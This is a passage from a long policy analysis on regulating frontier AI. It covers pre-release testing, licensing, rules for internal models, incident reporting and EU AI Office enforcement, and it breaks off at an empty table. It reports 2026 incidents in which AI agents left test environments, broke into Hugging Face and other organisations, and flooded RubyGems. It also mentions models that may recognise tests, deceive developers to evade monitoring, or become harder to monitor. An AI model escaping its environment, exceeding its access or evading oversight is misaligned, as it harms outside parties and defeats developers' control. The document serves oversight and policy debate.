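A Senate bill would have given the government access 45 days before release, but Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it. OpenAI proposed something similar on the day of the executive order. Its blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not forbid the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response.

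This could still influence a developer, because customers, insurers and courts would take notice if a company released a model after CAISI had warned of a serious flaw. Khan considers the combination workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo them. The blueprint also sets a deadline, and if CAISI misses it for lack of people or equipment, the developer may release the model without penalty.

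### How many testers would the government need?

That deadline makes the requirement depend on staffing. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and each evaluation takes 80 weeks of specialist work. That adds up to 2,400 weeks of work a year, enough to occupy 50 specialists for 48 weeks each. With only 25 specialists, half the models would legally go on sale without a full evaluation.

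Even 50 specialists might not be enough, because rivals often release models at around the same time. Four models submitted in the same week would need 320 specialist-weeks of work. Fifty specialists can do about 214 in 30 days and about 321 in 45 days, which is just enough. A developer with something to hide could also choose to submit its model when it knew CAISI was busy.

Completing four simultaneous evaluations within 30 days would take about 75 specialists. If each cost the government $500,000 a year, the total would be under $40 million, well within the $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act. Khan points out that the main difficulties are hiring experts whom AI companies also want and building secure computers for classified tests. Many of those experts will have worked for the developers they are testing, and some will hope to return, so CAISI would need rules on recusal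 and a waiting period before staff could take jobs with those developers.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension, instead of automatic permission, when CAISI misses a deadline. An extra 15 days would have been enough in the example. The extension should be available only once, or an understaffed agency could use it to delay models indefinitely. Congress could also require CAISI to publish how many evaluations it completes on time, so that legislators would notice a staff shortage before a dangerous model was released without a full evaluation.

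Khan also questions why Congress would build a private industry of verifiers to examine about five companies. Government testers might be quicker to set up and harder for developers to influence. Hadfield answers that the necessary tests don't exist yet. The best independent work comes from a few small organisations such as METR, which depend on whatever access developers grant them. A paid market would attract more money and talent to the field.

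A government team is better placed to run the final test of a very capable model, especially when the test uses secret information. Private specialists are more likely to invent new tests, and CAISI could hire them directly so that their income doesn't depend on the companies they examine.

### How does prior approval work in China?

China already requires permission for many public AI services. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The process usually has four steps:

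1. The developer checks its training data and tests the model against a technical standard.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and try out the model themselves.
4. The national office makes the final decision and adds approved services to a public register.

The standard published in February 2024 is unusually specific. It lists 31 types of risk, including political content that the state forbids, discrimination, and breaches of privacy. Developers must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The last rule is sensible, because a chatbot could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

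Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, so a government can run an approval system for hundreds of products. But the register lists only approved services, so outsiders can't tell how many developers failed, gave up or removed features to get approved.

The Chinese system is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes. It focuses heavily on what a chatbot says to the public, so a model could pass while being very good at hacking. The system doesn't apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A 90% pass mark is also far too low for the most dangerous questions. Heron's developer allowed only 1% of disguised requests to succeed.

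China's approval requirement hasn't visibly stopped its companies from competing. Nolan notes that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI keep coming close to the best American models. This only slightly weakens the claim that requiring permission to release must cripple an industry, because the Chinese rules mostly don't restrict training and research. The rules also give officials a convenient way to suppress political speech, and any country that adopted prior approval would have to prevent the same abuse.

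### Why did India withdraw its permission rule?

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected immediately. Within days, a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models.

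The ministry had demanded permission without saying which tests a model had to pass or how long a decision would take, so a developer that wanted to comply couldn't have known how. Two weeks is too short to show how a permission rule affects safety or innovation, but the episode does show that an authority must be ready to grant permission before it requires developers to get it.

### Should frontier models need a licence?

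The best argument for a licence is that some releases can't be reversed. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can recall every copy. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't take back weapon-making instructions that the model has already given someone. If the harm would be too large for any company to pay for, a regulator can only act usefully before release.

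A licence also makes delay bad for the developer. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer gains when CAISI is too busy to finish. If release needed permission, the developer would want CAISI to have plenty of good staff and would have a reason to send it complete evidence early. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, the possibility of rejection can make a company test more thoroughly.

One argument against requiring a licence is that nobody can yet say what a model must do to deserve one. Hadfield, who supports strict oversight, accepts that testers can't tell when they have tested enough to call a system safe. An official who has to decide anyway may approve a dangerous model and give it the government's endorsement, or reject a safe one for fear of blame. Delay can also be dangerous, since a model that finds software flaws also helps people repair them. Large companies can wait more easily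 than their small rivals. A licence for release also does nothing about a stolen model, or one that a foreign developer has already put online.

Whether a licensing requirement prevents more harm than it causes depends on numbers that people can estimate and debate. Suppose developers submit 100 models, two of them dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch 80% of dangerous models but wrongly delay 10% of safe ones. On average, the regulator would stop 1.6 dangerous models and delay 9.8 safe ones. If each delay costs society $300 million, the delays would cost about $2.9 billion in total. If each dangerous model had a 5% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, stopping them would prevent $16 billion of expected harm. If the chance were 0.1%, it would prevent only $0.3 billion. The expected benefit would equal the cost of the delays if the chance were a little under 1%.

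This calculation still overstates the licence's benefit, because a developer may voluntarily hold back a dangerous model after a bad test. If developers would do that three times out of four, the power to refuse release prevents only $4 billion of harm in the 5% case, and most of the benefit comes from the testing. A government that can't yet hire enough testers should therefore build its testing capacity before it seeks the power to refuse release.

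Requiring a licence for every frontier model would be premature. The case for requiring one is much stronger when a model has crossed a measurable danger threshold, as Heron did when it helped 31 of 100 volunteers pass. Officials could specify in advance which experiments the developer had to repeat with the safeguards in place, and what result would earn approval. They couldn't yet set such requirements for loss of control, because a good result may only mean that the model recognised the test.

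## Should the rules also cover training and use inside the company?

A licence for release doesn't cover internal deployment, which can last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research. A company may also decide never to sell its strongest model.

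During that time, a thief could steal Heron before it has any safeguards. Heron might also misuse the access to code, files and other computers that staff give it for their work. If it helps to build a stronger model, an unnoticed flaw in Heron could affect that model's training. This last risk is no longer remote. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

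### What happened in the summer of 2026?

In July 2026, during an internal test of cybersecurity skills, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026), there were about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own), and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The model with the largest role was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI released another of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, after the incident had begun.

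In a separate case that summer, an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Herbosch also describes a case from May in which OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages.

The known damage from the Hugging Face breach was far from catastrophic, but the breach shows that a model can harm outsiders without any customer misusing it. A rule triggered by release would not have applied to the internal model involved.

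### Does the EU AI Act cover a model that isn't on the market?

The AI Office has asked both companies for information. Euronews (2026) calls this the AI Act's first enforcement test. Lawyers for the companies and for the Commission may well disagree about whether the Act applies.

The EU AI Act binds developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. Under the Act's wording, as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a developer makes a model available by supplying it "for distribution or use" in the course of commercial activity, even free of charge. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point.

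On the narrow reading, the duties therefore begin at launch. OpenAI's internal model would fall outside the Act, and so would tests of models that the company planned to sell later. The plain words of the definitions support this reading. It also matches how the EU treats most goods. For example, a toymaker doesn't need a CE marking for a prototype in the workshop.

The broader reading is based on the developer's duties. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must assess risks along "the entire model lifecycle", including before launch, and may "only proceed with the development" if it finds them acceptable. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission counts that lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

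These whole-life duties are a good argument for covering training and internal use when a developer plans to sell the model in Europe. The argument is weaker for a model that stays in-house, because the developer can argue that the duties are meant to prepare for a launch and none is planned. Pistillo therefore treats the two cases separately.

The Commission's guidelines partly close the gap. They count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service it offers to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. So if Heron's developer never sold the model but used it to screen job applicants in Dublin, the duties for frontier models could still apply.

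Pistillo also suggests using the rules on AI systems, which apply when a company supplies a system "for own use in the Union". A tool that staff use internally might qualify, unless the company built and uses it only for scientific research. Training the next commercial product is hard to describe as purely scientific. But these rules impose different duties from those for frontier models, and they are hard to apply to a tool that only engineers in San Francisco use.

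| Heron's situation | Narrow reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in the EU | Covered | Covered |
| In training, with an EU launch planned | Not covered until launch | Covered from the large pre-training run |
| Used in-house to run a service for EU customers | Doubtful | Covered |
| Used in-house only to build the next model | Not covered | Arguable |

No court has ruled on whether the rules cover training and use inside the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The broader reading, that the rules apply before launch, is convincing for a model that a company plans to release, because a duty to find dangers before launch would be pointless if it began at launch. Even then, some lawyers think the AI Office can't enforce anything until launch. For a model used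 only for research, the broader reading has little support in the text.

The uncertainty already affects what regulators learn. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but not about RubyGems. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement brought the Hugging Face breach within the Act, and that OpenAI's report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the breach. The EU could settle this by amending the Act to cover internal use explicitly.

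### What do the US state laws require?

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. New York and Illinois copied this requirement. California also requires these developers to send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter.

The duty is light, since a developer doesn't need permission to start using a model internally and the law doesn't prescribe any tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* points out that the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer that assesses its models less thoroughly has less to report.

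The incident-reporting rules have a larger gap. In California, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If someone stole Heron, its developer might not have to tell the state until somebody got hurt, which would be too late to warn anyone. The institute proposes that developers report every theft of an unreleased model and every case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. It would also apply this duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model in the Hugging Face breach exceeded California's compute threshold. An executive order has already directed state officials to recommend a wider definition.

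The wording of Illinois's law goes slightly further by naming development as a trigger, according to a commentary on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (2026), but the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. The yearly audit will give the state an indirect check on internal use from 2028.

### Where could the law put a gate?

A legislature that wanted to act earlier could choose from four measures, and they suit different dangers:

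- **Notice before a large training run.** The developer tells the regulator when the run will start, how much computing it will use and how the company will protect the model.
- **Limits on network access.** During training and testing, the model can't reach the internet or the rest of the company's network unless the developer has approved the connection.
- **Review before internal use.** The developer tests the model before staff start working with it, and decides which files and tools it may use.
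- **A wait before the model helps build the next one.** Testers get time to find its faults before it can pass them on.

Notice is the easiest to provide because developers plan their computing long in advance. It would help CAISI avoid the problem of four models arriving in the same week, but it wouldn't stop anything. Limits on network access most directly address what went wrong in July, and an inspector can check them without knowing what the model can do.

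OpenAI has voluntarily adopted versions of several of these. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for a model with "Critical" capabilities, whether or not the company planned to deploy it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved.

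OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports a second pause from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Just before the pause ended, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

By November OpenAI had separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, and reviewed models before they moved from one stage to the next. It trains frontier models without live internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that the company can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

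The speed of that switch matters less than how quickly someone decides to use it. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something worrying, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. Hundreds of agents could do a lot in that hour, so an automatic stop for clear violations, such as reaching the internet, is worth more than a fast manual one.

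Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimated that it takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. If a developer spent $500 million a year running models during training and tests, monitoring would add about $100 million, which a rival that didn't monitor would save.

These measures show that a leading developer can require its own research to pass safety checks before continuing. But OpenAI alone decided when to pause, what counted as enough evidence and when to start again. In September the company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI did not propose in that statement that an outsider should approve it.

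### What would Amodei's plan add?

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), a technology writer, summarises them:

1. Developers would assess the risks every time they started training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government or licensed private testers would examine models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
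3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. Developers would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, perhaps for 60 to 90 days.
5. If a model crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, the law would block its training or deployment.

The power to block training is the biggest change from current law, because the US state laws only require developers to follow their own frameworks. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

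Anthropic has started with a weaker rule of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety and security staff may use it. It has also postponed pre-training its next generation of models from November to at least January, to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

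In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's earlier essay, arguing that the head of a company winning the race shouldn't set its pace. The objection is fair, because a leader gains when everyone behind it has to slow down. But it counts more against voluntary pacing than against a law, provided that officials rather than companies decide which models have to wait. Congress may at least consider a law once Democrats take control of both houses in January, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may respond coldly.

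### How much would a waiting period slow development?

The effect of a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next generation would take 180 days to develop with existing tools, and the new model makes the work *s* times faster. If the developer must wait *W* days and carries on with its old tools in the meantime, the next generation takes:

*W* + (180 − *W*) / *s* days

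| Wait | New model doubles the speed | New model makes work ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

The figures are invented, and they hold only if a shortage of chips doesn't slow the work first. In this example, the rule has little effect in ordinary times and a large effect when models improve faster than people can test them, which is the situation it is meant for. A 14-day wait delays the next model by a week when AI gives only modest help, but a 90-day wait makes development take more than five times as long when AI makes research ten times faster.

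A developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly more capable". A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, not the one just before it. A developer might also describe ordinary research as safety work. An evaluator inside the company would have a good chance of noticing this, but someone who read only the company's public reports would not.

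The waiting period helps only if testers use it to examine the model. Without an agreed list of tests, they would understand the model no better on day 90 than on day one.

### Can anyone judge the risk before training ends?

*Frontier AI regulation*, a 2023 paper that OpenAI published, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. If developers can't predict what a model will be able to do, officials can't predict it from reading a plan.

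OpenAI's experience supports part of this objection. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model built to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use it again. No review before internal use would have found those failures with the tests available at the time. But OpenAI found them while few people had access, which is a good reason to expand access in small steps.

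Some of the gates also don't need a forecast of the model's abilities. Before Heron's training begins, an inspector can check whether the training computers are connected to the internet, who could copy the model and whether the stop switch works. Tests at checkpoints, which Amodei proposed in 2023, can then show how dangerous the model is becoming. An early review should therefore judge the security of the training run and leave judging the model until it is finished and can be tested.

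### Would inspections expose trade secrets?

A developer's training methods may be its most valuable property, and each additional person with access could leak them. The danger is greater during training than at release, because the methods are new and competitors haven't yet seen the product.

Most of the gates require little secret information. A notice can state the amount of computing and the security measures without describing the training data or the model's design. Inspectors can test network controls at the company's offices and leave with only a record of the results. Evaluators with an employee's access will see much more, but bank supervisors already handle sensitive information about competing banks under duties of confidentiality. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, so it evidently considers the risk manageable.

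Evaluators should never need to take away a copy of the model, because doing so would create the risk of theft that the inspection is meant to reduce.

### What if rivals abroad don't have to wait?

A waiting period does the most harm if only some countries impose one. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the gap between the leading American companies at no more than a few months, and says their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. In the example above, where a new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays each generation by 45 days. If Chinese developers kept their pace and didn't wait, these delays would erase a six-month lead after four generations. In the tenfold case, the lead would be gone during the third generation.

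Amodei proposes combining the wait with tighter export controls and talks with China. That might succeed, but export controls take time to work and China may not agree to anything. A law could allow for this by letting the government shorten the wait if a foreign rival came close, as long as officials had to publish their reasons. Without that requirement, companies would claim that a rival was about to overtake them in order to get the wait shortened.

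The same objection is much weaker against rules on security. If a foreign government steals a developer's model, the developer loses its lead at once, however fast its research is. Securing the model and keeping it off the internet slow the work a little, but they also protect the lead that opponents of regulation want to keep. Congress could require those measures, and notice of large training runs, without waiting for an agreement with China.

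## What powers does a regulator need to investigate a developer and stop a product?

A ban on connecting a training run to the internet achieves little if nobody outside the company finds out about a breach. Officials mostly learn of problems from developers, their staff, or customers and victims who complain. They then need powers to check these reports and act on them.

### When must a developer report an incident?

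Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports that depend on the harm. California and New York each use a single category, the "critical safety incident", and define it similarly.

| Where | What triggers the report | Deadline for the first report |
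|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU, under the Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| EU, under the Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU, under the Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
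| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

What starts a reporting deadline matters more than how long the deadline is. Suppose a thief copies Heron and its developer notices on 10 March. Under the Code, the developer should tell the AI Office by 15 March. In California, a theft is reportable only once somebody gets hurt, so the 15 days might not start until June. New York's shorter deadline wouldn't help, because it would start just as late.

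California covers one kind of near miss. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get round its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement itself, so two companies could see the same behaviour and only one report it.

Makers of high-risk AI systems will instead report to national authorities under Article 73, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days. These reports will probably miss most biased hiring decisions, because the developer of the CV tool can't report discrimination that neither it nor the supermarket has noticed.

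Self-reporting also depends on how a company interprets its duties, as OpenAI showed when it treated the Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents differently. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

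### Why should whistleblower protection cover legal dangers?

An employee may know about a danger long before it causes an incident. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. This works well for fraud or illegal dumping, but less well for frontier AI, where the law leaves many important decisions to the developer.

Suppose an engineer thinks Heron's danger threshold of 20 points is far too high. The developer chose the threshold, published it and followed it, so the developer may not have broken California law. If the law protected only reports of lawbreaking, the developer could fire the engineer for telling the state about the danger. An engineer may also be unable to tell whether a company has broken the law, and guessing wrong could end the engineer's career.

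Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter in June 2024 that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Until shortly before the letter, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

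California's SB 53 partly solves the problem by protecting employees who report a developer's activities, even legal ones, if they have reasonable cause to believe that those activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who made the report each month what they are doing about it. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns that a test result has disappeared must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

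The EU's Whistleblower Directive now covers breaches of the AI Act. It also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it, so the engineer might be protected if the threshold defeated the purpose of the duty to reduce risk. But the engineer would have to win that argument in court, and clear protection would be better.

Companies may reasonably fear that a broad whistleblower rule would let an unhappy employee reveal trade secrets over an ordinary disagreement. A legislature can reduce that risk by protecting confidential reports to a regulator more strongly than disclosures to the press, and by requiring that the employee reasonably believe the danger is serious. The employee shouldn't have to prove that the belief was correct.

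Outsiders can also report problems to the AI Office. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on somebody else's model. These companies may be especially useful sources because they test a model against their own needs and notice when an update changes its behaviour. A panel of 60 independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. The panel held a special meeting on losses of control on 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

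### What can the AI Office do with a tip?

Suppose Heron's developer ran its attack test three times, failed twice and told the AI Office only about the pass. An employee then reports this through the whistleblower tool. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had powers to respond. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as designed to escalate step by step.

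Under Article 91, the AI Office can require technical documentation, model reports and other information it needs to check compliance. In this case it would ask for every attack test, with dates and results. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor warns that an inaccurate answer can itself lead to enforcement and a fine, so the developer would take a new risk if it left out the two failures again.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents aren't enough or the scientists' panel has raised an alert. The Office can demand access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code. In this case, the experts could send Heron 1,000 new disguised requests and count the dangerous answers, without having to rely on any of the developer's three results.

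Under **Article 93**, the AI Office can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If 4% of the experts' requests got through, the Office might first require better blocking software, and then require the developer to suspend the advanced biology features until the software worked.

If a developer offers a remedy during talks, such as independent attack tests every three months, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Settling saves years of litigation, but a vague promise would be almost impossible to enforce, so a useful commitment needs to specify a measurable requirement and a deadline.

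These powers are much stronger than anything in California, where the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but can't insist on testing a model. Under Article 93, however, the Commission can only request measures such as a recall, and the AI Office can't shut off a model itself. A developer that refuses a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### How has the AI Office used its powers so far?

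The AI Office began by making formal requests under Article 91. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. In an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week.

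A Commission spokesman told MLex, a regulatory news service, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, but only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety.

Virkkunen said the Commission's safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientists' panel in October that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they couldn't break out of.

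The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, which could undermine a safeguard that developers increasingly rely on.

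Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. More than three months after the first requests, it had not announced a compulsory evaluation, an order under Article 93 or a fine.

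That record shows that the AI Office can get large companies to answer questions, and it is too short to call the powers a failure. It is still unknown whether the office can make one of those companies change a model. Lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic can also argue that the Act doesn't cover models under test.

### Who polices high-risk AI systems?

The AI Office won't supervise most hiring software. For the CV tool, that job falls to a national market surveillance authority.

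Suppose the Irish authority has good reason to think the tool rejects qualified women too often. It can demand the technical file and the test data, and the source code if other ways of checking have failed. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority gives the developer at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the developer does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the tool in Ireland. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the ban or restriction counts as justified and the other countries must act too.

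Article 82 lets an authority require changes to a high-risk AI system that fully complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. Many product laws lack this power. Like good whistleblower protection, it covers products that are legal but dangerous. It is particularly useful for high-risk AI because the developer sets so many of its own limits.

The national route has weaknesses for now, because the main duties for these systems don't start until December 2027 and many countries have been slow to prepare. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was 2 August 2025.

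The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 moved some cases from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both, as well as AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions are mainly for regulated products and for sensitive areas such as policing and border control. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, whereas the Irish authority would supervise the same tool if a small Irish company built it on OpenAI's model.

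Central supervision makes sense for the first tool, because one team can examine the model and the product together and 27 authorities don't have to repeat the work. But it gives an office with few staff many more products to supervise.

### Should a regulator start by talking?

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should usually begin with persuasion and escalate only when it fails. They drew this as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with advice and discussion. The levels above it are, in order, warnings, penalties, suspension of a licence and loss of the licence.

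They reason that companies have mixed motives. Many want to obey the law, and immediately punishing them destroys their goodwill and wastes the regulator's money. Others will exploit a regulator that only tries to persuade them. A regulator can deal with both kinds, without knowing in advance which is which, by starting gently, punishing those that refuse to cooperate and forgiving those that improve.

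Much of the pyramid's deterrent effect comes from its intermediate sanctions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard would cost Heron's developer €40 million and losing the EU market would cost it €1 billion. If the developer sees only a 1% chance that officials would remove a popular model, it expects to lose €10 million by refusing, so it refuses. Now suppose officials can also suspend the advanced biology features, which would cost the developer €100 million, and the developer thinks this is 60% likely. Its expected loss from suspension alone is €60 million, so it installs the safeguard. A regulator with only one drastic power may therefore fail to deter developers, because they doubt the regulator will use it.

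The AI Office's "first tool of choice" is the technical compliance dialogue, in which officials and a developer discuss the company's safety practices, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office may use its formal powers when a dialogue isn't enough.

The AI Office's first year is a rough test of persuasion without penalties, because the Office couldn't punish developers until August 2026. According to Bertuzzi (2026), an official said in March that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, even the training data summary that the law already required. This is consistent with Ayres and Braithwaite's view that persuasion works best when both sides know what will happen if it fails.

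The August requests also followed the theory quite closely, in that the Commission went easier on companies that had cooperated. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions didn't go to every developer because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some. The copyright questions went to companies that had ignored informal questions or hadn't published the summary. A week later Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

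On 11 September a Commission spokesman went further, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Mentioning its most severe powers requires no resources and may make the dialogues more productive, provided developers believe the Commission would use them.

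The AI Office's approach has three weak points, the most serious of which is how long it could take. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X under that law in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect, but didn't issue its first penalty until December 2025. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in two years. The AI Office could reduce the problem by announcing in advance how long a dialogue may last before it makes a formal request, and how long a request may go unanswered before it starts an evaluation.

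The dialogues are also private, so outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is being patient or weak. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that friendly regulators would end up serving the industry, and proposed giving public interest groups access to the same information and a seat in the negotiations. Full access would be risky when the information could help an attacker, but the AI Office could still publish how many dialogues it holds, how long they take and how many lead to a change.

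A regulator can't start with its mildest measures and escalate gradually if the first violation may be a catastrophe. Persuasion is a sensible first response to a missing copyright summary. But if Heron's safeguards fail and people are already asking it for help with a weapon, the AI Office should be able to request a suspension on the first day and discuss the details afterwards. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups ask for the full range of measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about themselves. The second request is more urgent because officials who can't check a company's claims don't know when to escalate.

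### Have regulators ever stopped an AI product?

Regulators have stopped AI products several times, usually much faster than the AI Office has acted. They used privacy law, traffic rules and laws on illegal content.

| Product | Legal basis | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
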